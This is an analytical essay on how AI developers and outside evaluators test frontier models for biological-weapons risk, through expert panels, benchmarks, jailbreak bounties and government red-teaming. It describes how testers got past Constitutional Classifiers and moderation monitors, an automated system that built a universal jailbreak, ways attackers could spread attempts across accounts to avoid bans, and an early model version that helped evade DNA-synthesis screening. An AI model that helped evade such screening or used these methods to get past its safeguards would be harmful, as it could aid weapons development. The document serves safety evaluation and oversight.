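Neither card specifies whether testers read the answers on their own laptops or on locked-down computers from which they could not copy text. SecureBio's staff reached the helpful-only agent through the ChatGPT platform, and OpenAI ran some of the GPT-5 campaigns on an internal testing platform. An agent that browses the web might also reveal the subject of the test to the operators of outside websites through its searches and page requests.

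The experts on the panel both asked the questions and rated the answers, which kept the number of readers low. OpenAI used automated grading for another set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. It wrote the questions and detailed scoring rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. A version of o1-preview without safeguards then graded the answers, and OpenAI checked that its grades agreed with a trusted biosecurity expert's. Automated grading means fewer people have to read hazardous text, but a rubric detailed enough to recognize a correct answer contains much of that answer, so it needs the same protection as the model's outputs.

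OpenAI keeps and reuses some of the text that testers produce. Sixteen red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked ChatGPT Agent's safeguards and attached whole conversations to their reports to OpenAI. The company turned prompts from a similar campaign into a standard test of the model's safety training, which it used again for GPT-5. Another set, for testing its automated monitor, includes jailbreaks that an earlier version missed, along with the model's answers. Biology experts labeled each example by hand. OpenAI has a good reason to keep this material, because it cannot confirm that a fix works without trying the old attack again.

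Testers may also share text with each other. In a ten-day campaign against GPT-5, 19 people with biology doctorates used a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, to discuss their work and build on each other's findings. In about 380 hours they reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of the reports contained specific information of practical use for developing a weapon, and said its monitor would have blocked all three. The channel probably made the group more effective, but it also exposed each method to people who might never have found it themselves. The system card mentions no rules on what testers could post and does not describe what happened to the channel afterwards.

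Under zero data retention, OpenAI would not keep its copy. According to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI still screens the model's answers to business customers on this arrangement for hazardous biology and can act on what it detects. A biosecurity test may have to run without the filter. When SecureBio assessed two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it had access to them for a week with biological content filtering switched off.

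In the two 2025 system cards, as in its contract excerpts, OpenAI does not disclose who can read an expert's outputs after grading, whether the expert must delete their own copy, or when the company deletes its copy.

Published results include dangerous answers only as part of an average. OpenAI describes the safeguards sections of both cards as summaries of an internal report, which contains details it considers unsuitable for publication, such as information useful to attackers. Its Safety Advisory Group relied on the internal version when it found the safeguards sufficient. Some task descriptions are also deliberately vague. According to the ChatGPT Agent card, completing one SecureBio task would reliably let a malicious actor obtain a pathogen by evading "a well-established governance mechanism", which the card does not name.

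The GPT-5 card gives much more detail about cyberattacks. It describes one attack on a simulated network step by step and includes a lightly edited passage in which the model explains its plan. The target existed only for the test, so readers could learn how capable the model was without learning how to break into a particular company, but no biological procedure has such an artificial target.

### Testing without producing the dangerous text

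Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by testing something less dangerous. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a well-known early attempt released by Li, Pan and colleagues in 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They cover knowledge close to what a weapon maker would need, and the researchers removed sensitive material before publication, partly to comply with US export controls. Anyone could therefore run the test and check a developer's score. But published questions can end up in training data, and picking the right answer from a list takes much less skill than planning or carrying out an experiment.

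Leaked answers can change whether a model outscores experts. OpenAI adapted 108 questions from ProtocolQA, a public test in which the model must find the error in a published laboratory procedure. It first reported a score of 43% for a helpful-only o3 with web access, just above the median expert's 42%. After OpenAI did more to exclude contaminated results, the score fell, and every model was below the median expert. When it tested GPT-5, OpenAI blocked certain websites and reviewed the runs that an automated check had flagged for cheating.

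The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. In the GPT-5 system card, o3 scored 42.0% on it and GPT-5 scored 41.4%, while human experts averaged 22.6% on questions chosen to match their specialties. Question format affects scores considerably. In OpenAI's own evaluation, which used 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, the human baseline was 40% when each question had one correct option. After SecureBio switched to a harder version with several correct options, the median expert scored 22.1%.

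GPT-5 scored nearly double the experts' 22.6%, but OpenAI still had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. The test shows only that a model knows many obscure things about laboratory work, which the experts can actually do. Because the questions are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether they are sound or how relevant they are to weapons.

Another approach is to write new questions about ordinary science. For OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps if a procedure came from a publication. They then made up three realistic mistakes for each. Twelve other experts took the test, and the top fifth of them scored 36.4% or more. GPT-5 scored highest among the models, only one percentage point above o3. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test, which covers rare expertise, also serves as a harmless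 proxy. On ten of its questions that depended on searching the literature, ChatGPT Agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5, but a result from so few questions is at most suggestive.

None of these tests includes a user. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biosecurity-relevant tasks that can be done entirely on a computer. Participants could combine several models, for instance to check one against another, and recorded their best answer and their confidence at regular intervals. Novices with AI models outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. This is stronger evidence of uplift than a panel's opinion, though it does not cover laboratory work.

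*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) focuses on that last step. It argues that a large gap separates describing a dangerous biological design from executing it, especially for people without relevant expertise. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people acquire it through years of practice and seldom write it down. The paper therefore distinguishes uplift in knowledge from "real uplift", an improvement in what an unskilled person can do in the laboratory.

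Evaluators can study laboratory work safely by using harmless organisms. OpenAI had GPT-5 propose changes to a laboratory procedure and revise them as experimental results came in. Because of the biosecurity implications, OpenAI chose a benign experimental system, limited the scope of the task and used the results in its risk assessments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test of GPT-6.2 Astra that the company Sequitur Research ran in simulation. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms that stood in for dangerous ones, and plan how to check its work.

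A simulation cannot show whether a novice has steady hands, and a harmless organism may be easier to obtain and more tolerant of mistakes than a dangerous one. More fundamentally, any proxy task in biology is informative only if success on it predicts success on the real task, and the direct way to confirm that is to attempt the real task. That would be too dangerous, and it may also violate the weapons conventions and national security laws that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns researchers about. Evaluators instead have to argue that the proxy is predictive because the two tasks require similar skills.

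### Tests of the 2026 models

Models have since moved further ahead of experts on written tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. These scores exclude questions the model refused to answer. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and highly specialized knowledge, so SecureBio saw no clear jump in ability.

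The more useful finding was how much each layer of safeguards contributed. SecureBio could see this by comparing several configurations of the same model, which OpenAI gave it access to on October 26. Some had every protection the public would get. One had the separate biological filters switched off but kept the refusals the model had learned in training. Another was "railfree", SecureBio's word for helpful-only.

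One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help someone evade the screening that companies use to avoid selling dangerous DNA sequences. With the filters off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which SecureBio considered risky because the advice could still apply to dangerous sequences. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The configurations with full safeguards had blocked the requests, so a tester with access only to the public product would have missed the weakness. It could have mattered later if someone got past the filters or had permission to use the model without them.

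OpenAI's own tests have also moved towards advanced research. Its June 2026 card for GPT-Rosalind 5.5 lists tasks in protein and DNA design alongside the familiar troubleshooting questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for High capability tests, Critical capability tests and additional assessments. One test that Turner quotes asks the model to predict the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics had run but not yet published. As with the virology questions, the model cannot have seen the answers in training. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High in biology and chemistry, the same rating it gave ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

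Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons capability. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic ran a virology trial with a control group for Claude Mythos Preview, the model described in its *System Card* (April 2026). *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card's risk evaluations, gives the main figures. Participants who used Mythos Preview produced work with 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with a version of Mythos Preview that worked as an agent. The same model scored about 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test.

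The trial gives better evidence of uplift than OpenAI's panel of seven, because it measured what people produced with and without a model. It is less informative about CB-2, which concerns experts. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if there were no safeguards. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found CB-1 capability but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

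Evaluators have few good ways to reduce that uncertainty. Models now do so well on the formal tests that evaluators can no longer use a high score to distinguish a capable assistant from a substitute for a leading scientist. Anthropic therefore relies more on red teaming, trials and expert judgment. Few people can serve as graders, because the best judges of whether a model can replace rare experts are those experts themselves, and independent graders are even harder to find.

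### Redaction and the reader's ability to check

Readers cannot check the central judgment in any of these tests because they do not see the scenario, the answer or the reasons an expert gave it a high score. If the seven experts had been too impressed by fluent text, or too quick to dismiss answers over small errors, readers could not tell from the ChatGPT Agent card. Developers say they withhold this material because it could help someone kill people.

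The developers are right to withhold the answers, and their argument also applies to the scores. SecureBio found that ChatGPT Agent was more accurate than earlier models at identifying the ways to cause the most harm with the least effort. Even without any transcripts, an attacker could use a table of scores for each scenario to decide which plans to abandon and which to pursue with a jailbroken model, so withholding that table seems reasonable.

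Much of the missing information would not help an attacker, though. OpenAI could publish the number of tasks behind the 7.7, the spread of the scores, how far the experts disagreed, and how long it keeps their transcripts. It evidently does not consider statistics hazardous in themselves, because it published sample sizes, confidence intervals and significance tests for the novice quizzes. Concern about information hazards can't explain why OpenAI gave so much less detail about the expert panel.

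A second panel could check some of the rest. Its members could regrade a sample of the transcripts under the same security as the first panel, without seeing the original scores, and the developer could publish how often the two panels agreed. Readers would still have to trust that the sample was fair, but they would no longer depend on seven people's unchecked opinions. SecureBio already does something similar for methods. Its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra compares the assessment with AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent evaluations. OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, but SecureBio kept control of the methodology.

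The need for checking also depends on which way the developer decided. When OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High as a precaution, the main consequences of a mistake were extra safeguards and some frustrated biologists. When Anthropic decides that a model falls short of CB-2, a mistake could leave a more dangerous model with too little protection. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1 from outside, noted that the newest automated test for CB-2 it knew of dated from the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. An outsider can establish that from public documents, but would need to see the work that Anthropic's experts graded to judge whether the human-run tests made up for the age of the automated ones.

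## Bounties for breaking biological safeguards

A bounty offers outsiders a cash prize for getting past a model's safeguards, whereas the expert panels measured what a model could do with its refusals removed. Software companies have long paid for reports of security flaws, and OpenAI and Anthropic have adapted the practice to universal jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons. Both companies write the forbidden questions themselves. They differ most in what they publish. Anthropic has reported participants, hours and failures, while OpenAI has announced terms four times without including results.

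### OpenAI's terms

The first round covered only ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), applicants sent their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan, and OpenAI also invited people from a vetted list of trusted biology red teamers. Everyone accepted needed an existing ChatGPT account and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

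OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first entrant to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the company's questions from a new conversation. The first team to get all ten answered with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI could also choose to pay smaller awards for partial success.

| Opened | Scope | Questions | Top prize | Prize for using several prompts | Must avoid moderation? |
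|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 17, 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 | Not listed |
| August 25, 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | Not listed | Yes |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 onward | Not stated | $50,000 | Not listed | Not stated |

For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the number of questions at ten and the prizes unchanged but required the winning prompt to work "without prompting moderation". OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) does not define moderation, but it presumably means the automated monitors that screen conversations and can block an answer or flag an account. Under this condition, a tester no longer wins if the model writes a full answer and a monitor flags it too late to stop it, even though a real attacker would have the answer.

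OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) halved the list to five questions and dropped the $10,000 prize. It also restricted testing to Codex Desktop, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding agent. If ChatGPT has different filters, a failure to break the safeguards in Codex Desktop would be little evidence that ChatGPT's are secure. Applicants no longer had to submit a plan. Testing ran from April 28 to July 27, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

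On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned this round into a standing private program with rolling applications and doubled the top prize. Participants still sign a non-disclosure agreement. The higher prize also applied to GPT-5.5, which had 18 days of testing left. The original prize was for the *first* universal jailbreak, so it may be that nobody had won it in ten weeks, or OpenAI may have decided to pay more than one winner.

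### What a fixed list prevents, and what it misses

With a fixed list of questions, the developer decides in advance which dangerous answers the test can produce. Testers don't have to think up dangerous questions, so the program can admit people who are good at jailbreaks but know little biology. A fixed list also produces fewer kinds of hazardous text than the open-ended probing by OpenAI's expert panel. Grading is easier too, because the developer can prepare a scoring guide for each question.

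The developer can also choose questions whose answers would do little harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the ten questions in Anthropic's first bounty of this kind as "non-infohazardous". Such questions serve as proxies for more harmful ones. A prompt that gets past the safeguards on the proxies would probably get past them on the more harmful questions too, so testers don't have to ask those.

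The weakness is that the result depends heavily on which questions are chosen. In Anthropic's bounty, the hardest question was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend questions close to what a malicious person would need to know, which makes it somewhat harder to choose harmless ones.

The number of questions also affects how hard the prize is to win. If a prompt has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it has about an 11% chance of working on all ten and a 33% chance of working on all five. OpenAI's cut from ten questions to five could have made the prize three times easier to win, or harder if it kept the most resistant questions. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI has published neither list.

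Testing a model on a fixed list of requests can't reveal a weakness in how it handles a kind of request that isn't on the list. SecureBio found the DNA-screening weakness in an early GPT-6.2 Astra because it brought its own test and had a version without the outer filters. Bounty participants had neither, and although they could have found the weakness by accident, OpenAI's terms gave them no reason to look for it.

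### Four answers out of five

Suppose a tester in the GPT-5.5 round finds a prompt that gets complete answers to the first four questions and nothing useful on the fifth. Under the contest's rules, the safeguards have held and the tester doesn't win the main prize, though OpenAI may pay a smaller award.

An attacker who finds the same prompt may need only one answer. Sharma and colleagues provide a simple model of what that answer is worth. They assume that a person completes a step of a scientific process 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer, 50% of the time with half the detail and 5% of the time with less. Treating OpenAI's five questions as five such steps, which is an assumption, gives these chances of success:

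| What the attacker needs | With no safeguards | With the tester's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers | 77% | 4% |
| Only one of the first four | 95% | 95% |
| Only the fifth | 95% | 5% |

The 4% comes from multiplying four steps at 95% by one at 5%. The safeguards mostly stop an attacker who needs all five steps, but they do almost nothing to stop one who was stuck only on the second. The contest treats both cases alike.

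The attacker could also look for a second prompt that works only on the fifth question. With both prompts, the chance of completing all five steps is back to 77%. Under the GPT-5 terms, a team that answered every question this way could have won $10,000. The GPT-5.5 terms guarantee no award for it, although the attacker gets the same five answers as the winner of the main prize.

There is still a good argument for concentrating on universal jailbreaks. Novices can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one and need help with nearly every step, so they would soon get stuck with a method that works only some of the time. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a 50-step process. Based on their most successful tester's record, they assume that attackers would get full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. In their simulation, the safeguards typically reduced the chance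 of finishing by a factor of about 100,000.

For a single step, the same assumptions reduce the chance of success only from 95% to 77%. The argument is therefore much weaker for trained people, who may need help with just a few steps. The experts who tested ChatGPT Agent expected it to help people with laboratory experience most. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real users could recover from a bad answer by asking again.

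### Anthropic's bounties and public demonstration

Anthropic built its programs around Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that screen a user's messages and the main model's answers. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects (the "constitution"). In the first bounty, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for breaking a system it had not yet released. It ran the program by invitation through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties.

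About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, after using an older Claude model to score most applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics. Of those invited, 183 took an active part over two months. They filed 113 reports, of which Anthropic excluded 28, mostly because they were invalid or off topic. No report succeeded on all ten questions, even at the lower standard of half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One seemed to, but it relied on a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the filter. At the stricter standard of full detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions.

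The bounty showed that a very restrictive filter could withstand two months of attacks. That filter refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which few customers would accept, so the result does not show that a usable filter could do the same.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 13,960 people tried it, and 339 got past at least one question. Four entrants cleared all eight, all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. It paid the four $55,000 in total and published their names.

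The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways, although participants had only a week. They learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged throughout instead of repairing it as attacks came in.

Anthropic returned to private bounties in May 2025 with a program announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $25,000 and invited the earlier participants back to attack new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four days after that program ended, it moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on social media or public forums, which private bounties would miss.

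*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports the later results, from tests of four filter designs. In these tests, a universal jailbreak gets answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's on all eight questions, and a "high-risk" attack does so on more than five.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
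|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is the most informative. It covers Anthropic's later version of the design that survived the first bounty, which now refused less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic. Testers found four universal jailbreaks and estimated that each took them 27 hours on average. Most of the apparent strength in the first bounty may therefore have come from how readily the earlier filter refused requests, although the later testers also had more practice.

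The third row needs a correction, which Cunningham and colleagues give in a footnote. Expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. So a bounty can end without a winner even when a universal jailbreak exists.

No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming. It also had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks of the four systems, but that rate is based on one attack in 198,000 attempts. At the two-stage filter's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 1.7 high-risk attacks, so the improvement on that design could easily be chance. The improvement on the older design is more convincing, since that design's rate would have produced 3.7.

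The tests of the final system used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has since changed both its models and its filters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 the company cut biology blocks on the newer Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The earlier bounty results don't show how well the loosened filter works.

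Anthropic also disclosed that it had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). No bounty could have found this gap, because participants attack a filter that the developer has switched on for them and cannot notice where it is off.

### How the prizes affect what testers try

Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys. The best estimate is that participants worked 4,720 hours, so they averaged about $20 an hour, though most presumably earned nothing. Testers who want to be paid will tend to stop once they have done what the rules reward.

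This happened to Anthropic, which paid for any answer with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have led testers to more powerful attacks. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading more than they defeated the filter, so their answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested.

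Anthropic changed the rules in response for its two most recent designs. It raised the maximum payment to $35,000, added a bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the detail, and gave participants sample questions with their scoring guides. It also paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones. This should make testers more ambitious, but it complicates the comparison between designs. A tester who has cleared six of the eight questions now has less reason to report it, and Anthropic counts such reports as high-risk attacks. Some of the fall in the rate of high-risk attacks could therefore come from the payment scheme. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions at the same time.

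OpenAI's rules are closer to winner-takes-all. The first two rounds guaranteed prizes only for the first universal jailbreak and the first team to clear every question with several prompts. The third guaranteed a prize only for the first universal jailbreak. Rules like these favor submitting early over refining an attack, and give rival entrants a reason not to help each other. In the GPT-5 campaign, by contrast, biologists shared methods on Slack. OpenAI's biological terms also don't state how often a winning prompt must work, whereas its separate Safety Bug Bounty requires attacks that hijack a user's AI agent to succeed at least half the time.

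The size of the prize also affects who takes part. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that OpenAI now pays up to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws in its ordinary security. That is more than three times the top biological prize. A skilled person deciding what to work on would notice the difference, though the two kinds of work require different skills and the security figure is for rare cases.

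### Participants' accounts

People who try hundreds of times to extract weapons information look like the users a developer wants to ban. OpenAI requires participants to have an existing ChatGPT account and then brings them onto a bounty platform. In its four public announcements, it never promises that failed attempts won't lead to a suspension. From GPT-5 on, an attempt that triggers moderation can't win, but the terms don't specify what happens to the account. The private agreements may well cover this, but applicants can't know before they apply, and the account at risk could be one they use for work.

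Anthropic's arrangements are a little clearer. In the first bounty, it counted people as active only if its classifiers had blocked them at least three times, so it evidently expected blocks and let participants continue. For the two-stage and final systems, it replaced free credits with a model name reserved for testers. Cunningham and colleagues say this was meant to make testing easier and prevent misuse of the platform. They do not mention bans, though a reserved name would also make it easy to exempt testers from enforcement.

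The worry about misuse had some basis. When counting attempts, Anthropic left out users whose queries the classifiers blocked 5% of the time or less, because they might have joined to use the model for something else. In its separate program for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic requires testers to open accounts with a HackerOne email address. This helps it match reports to people, but identifying testers doesn't commit the company to leaving their accounts alone, as a safe harbor would. Anthropic's account of the public demonstration describes no protection from bans. It mentions that in normal use the company could investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers, which implies that it didn't do so during the demonstration.

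### Secrecy and the case for publishing failures

OpenAI has good reason to keep winning prompts secret, at least until it finds a fix, and the same prompt may work on other companies' models. News of a jailbreak can also harm the developer. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a jailbreak technique that led to US export controls. Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

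But OpenAI's agreement also covers "findings" and "communications", and the public terms give no end date for the duty of confidentiality. Participants can't tell anyone whether they cleared every question or how long they spent trying. The public therefore doesn't know whether anyone has broken the biological safeguards on GPT-5, how long it took or whether OpenAI fixed the problem. Without those facts, the existence of a bounty is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

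OpenAI could publish the number of participants, the hours they spent, how many questions they cleared and the date of any fix, and still withhold every prompt and answer. The main objection is that attackers might try harder if they knew someone had succeeded. Anthropic took that risk when it announced the winners of its demonstration, and it has continued to run bounties and publish the results. Its openness is partly self-interested, since the papers also advertise its classifiers, and the experts' success against the two-stage filter appears only in a footnote. Still, readers can find the footnote and discount the claims accordingly.

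Outside assessors have shown that delaying publication can work too. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on October 30, 2026, and published its account less than five weeks later, on December 2, after OpenAI had corrected the weakness.

Secrecy is hardest to defend when the company doesn't respond. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher described several ways around the protections on Anthropic's chatbots in July, then complained in December that one still worked and that nobody was answering emails. This is only the researcher's account, but a participant in OpenAI's bounty could not make such a complaint publicly, because the agreement covers the correspondence as well as the jailbreak. OpenAI could fix this by letting participants disclose, after 90 days for example, that they had reported a universal jailbreak and whether the company had replied.

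## Government institutes testing company safeguards

Bounty participants attack safeguards with little more access than a customer has. In 2025, two government bodies tested the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic with access to unreleased versions and internal documents, and with some protections switched off. One was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. The other was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Neither is a regulator, and both need a company's consent to test its unreleased models.

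### The agreements

In August 2024, the US institute signed memoranda of understanding with both companies. The memoranda gave it access to new models before and after release so that it could assess their capabilities and risks and develop ways to reduce the risks, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Such a memorandum usually records what the parties intend and gives neither side much to enforce in court. AISI also calls its work with the two companies voluntary.

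In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect orders from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists the agreements' purposes as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements, and informing the government about AI capabilities and international competition. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards.

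The announcements describe the agreements but do not reproduce them, so outsiders cannot compare the agreements' terms on dangerous outputs or publication with the clauses OpenAI has published for private assessors. They can, however, examine the companies' accounts of the work.

### What the institutes tested in 2025

The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published on the same day in September 2025.

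| | CAISI with OpenAI | AISI with OpenAI | Both institutes with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Security of ChatGPT Agent as a product | Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Constitutional Classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Non-public access | Early access to ChatGPT Agent | Prototype safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy on biology, the safety monitor's reasoning | Prototype classifiers and their scores, helpful-only models, design documents, known weaknesses |
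| Switched off | Nothing listed | Selected safeguards and enforcement, including account bans | All safeguards in some versions; no mention of account bans |
| Findings | Two vulnerabilities | More than a dozen detailed reports | No total given |
| Time to a fix | One business day | Not stated | Not stated |

Testers need to switch safeguards off because they cannot tell which layer stopped a failed attack on the full system. Suppose a model's trained refusals and a separate monitor each stop 95% of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in 400 gets past both, but if they fail on the same attacks, one in 20 does. Testers can tell these cases apart by attacking each layer alone and then both together. Anthropic's testers worked in roughly this order, developing attacks on unprotected models and then refining them against stronger and stronger defenses.

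The internal information also made the search faster. OpenAI's monitor is a model that reasons in writing before it judges a conversation, and AISI could read that reasoning. Anthropic showed testers the scores its classifiers assigned, so they could see whether a failed attempt had come close. Real attackers have neither advantage, and OpenAI notes that some of the failures would have been much harder for them to find. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how exposed the public was.

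AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on particular results. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, repaired its policy enforcement, or trained its classifiers further. AISI also found places where harmful content could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, which a test of the model alone would have missed. OpenAI does not say whether it resolved every report.

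The research nonprofit FAR.AI found less than AISI in a shorter test of ChatGPT Agent. In 40 hours, it found three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*. FAR.AI also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring, which could be a single point of failure. AISI had more time and more access, so it is unclear from this comparison which mattered more.

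Anthropic's work with the two institutes began as consultations and grew into continuing access, with daily contact at critical times. The testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests from the classifiers. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but it restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because patching that attack alone would have left it open to similar ones. The testers also built a system that improved attacks automatically and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. In September, Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defenses.

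### A ban that nobody tested

OpenAI disabled its account bans for AISI so that the testers wouldn't keep losing their accounts. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full system, and its attempts set off many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably flag a real attacker who tried the same thing, and that a ban would eventually follow.

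The inference is plausible, but the test could not confirm it. Because bans were off, nobody observed how many attempts an attacker would get before losing the account, or whether the attacker could continue from a new one. An attacker could also develop the attack across several accounts so that none collects many flags. OpenAI could check this by turning enforcement back on for a final round and having AISI start again with ordinary accounts. It has not said whether it did.

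### Who tells the public

Most of what the public knows about these government tests comes from the companies the institutes tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI) notice *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is short, praises the access the institute received, and directs readers to the two companies' posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same. OpenAI's account is also the public source for AISI's view that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger.

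Neither company published severity ratings, dates for each report or a list of unresolved problems. Later results have also appeared in company documents, such as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, which has separate sections on the cyber evaluations by CAISI and AISI.

### Why a state body can hold more

A developer may be willing to give a government institute material that it would not send to a contractor. Government staff can hold security clearances, which require background investigations. A cleared specialist can check a model's answers against secret knowledge of real weapons and catch errors, or dangerous accuracy, that someone limited to published science would miss. Governments also have secure premises, where computers are cut off from the internet and guards control what people carry out. NIST says CAISI's 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments. Specialists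 from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes the nuclear testing of Claude, which depends on the same kind of arrangement.

The state can also enforce secrecy with criminal law. Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, a civil servant commits an offense by disclosing official information without authority if the disclosure is likely to lead to a crime. Disclosing a working weapons protocol would probably qualify. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to leak trade secrets that companies have shared with the government. Neither law has a two-year limit like the one in OpenAI's published expiry clause. A private evaluator can also obtain security clearance, but only with a government sponsor,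 because an AI developer cannot grant it by contract.

These powers show what the institutes could do with a dangerous answer, but it is unclear how they handled the biological outputs in 2025. Neither company describes where the testers stored the text, who read it or when they erased it.

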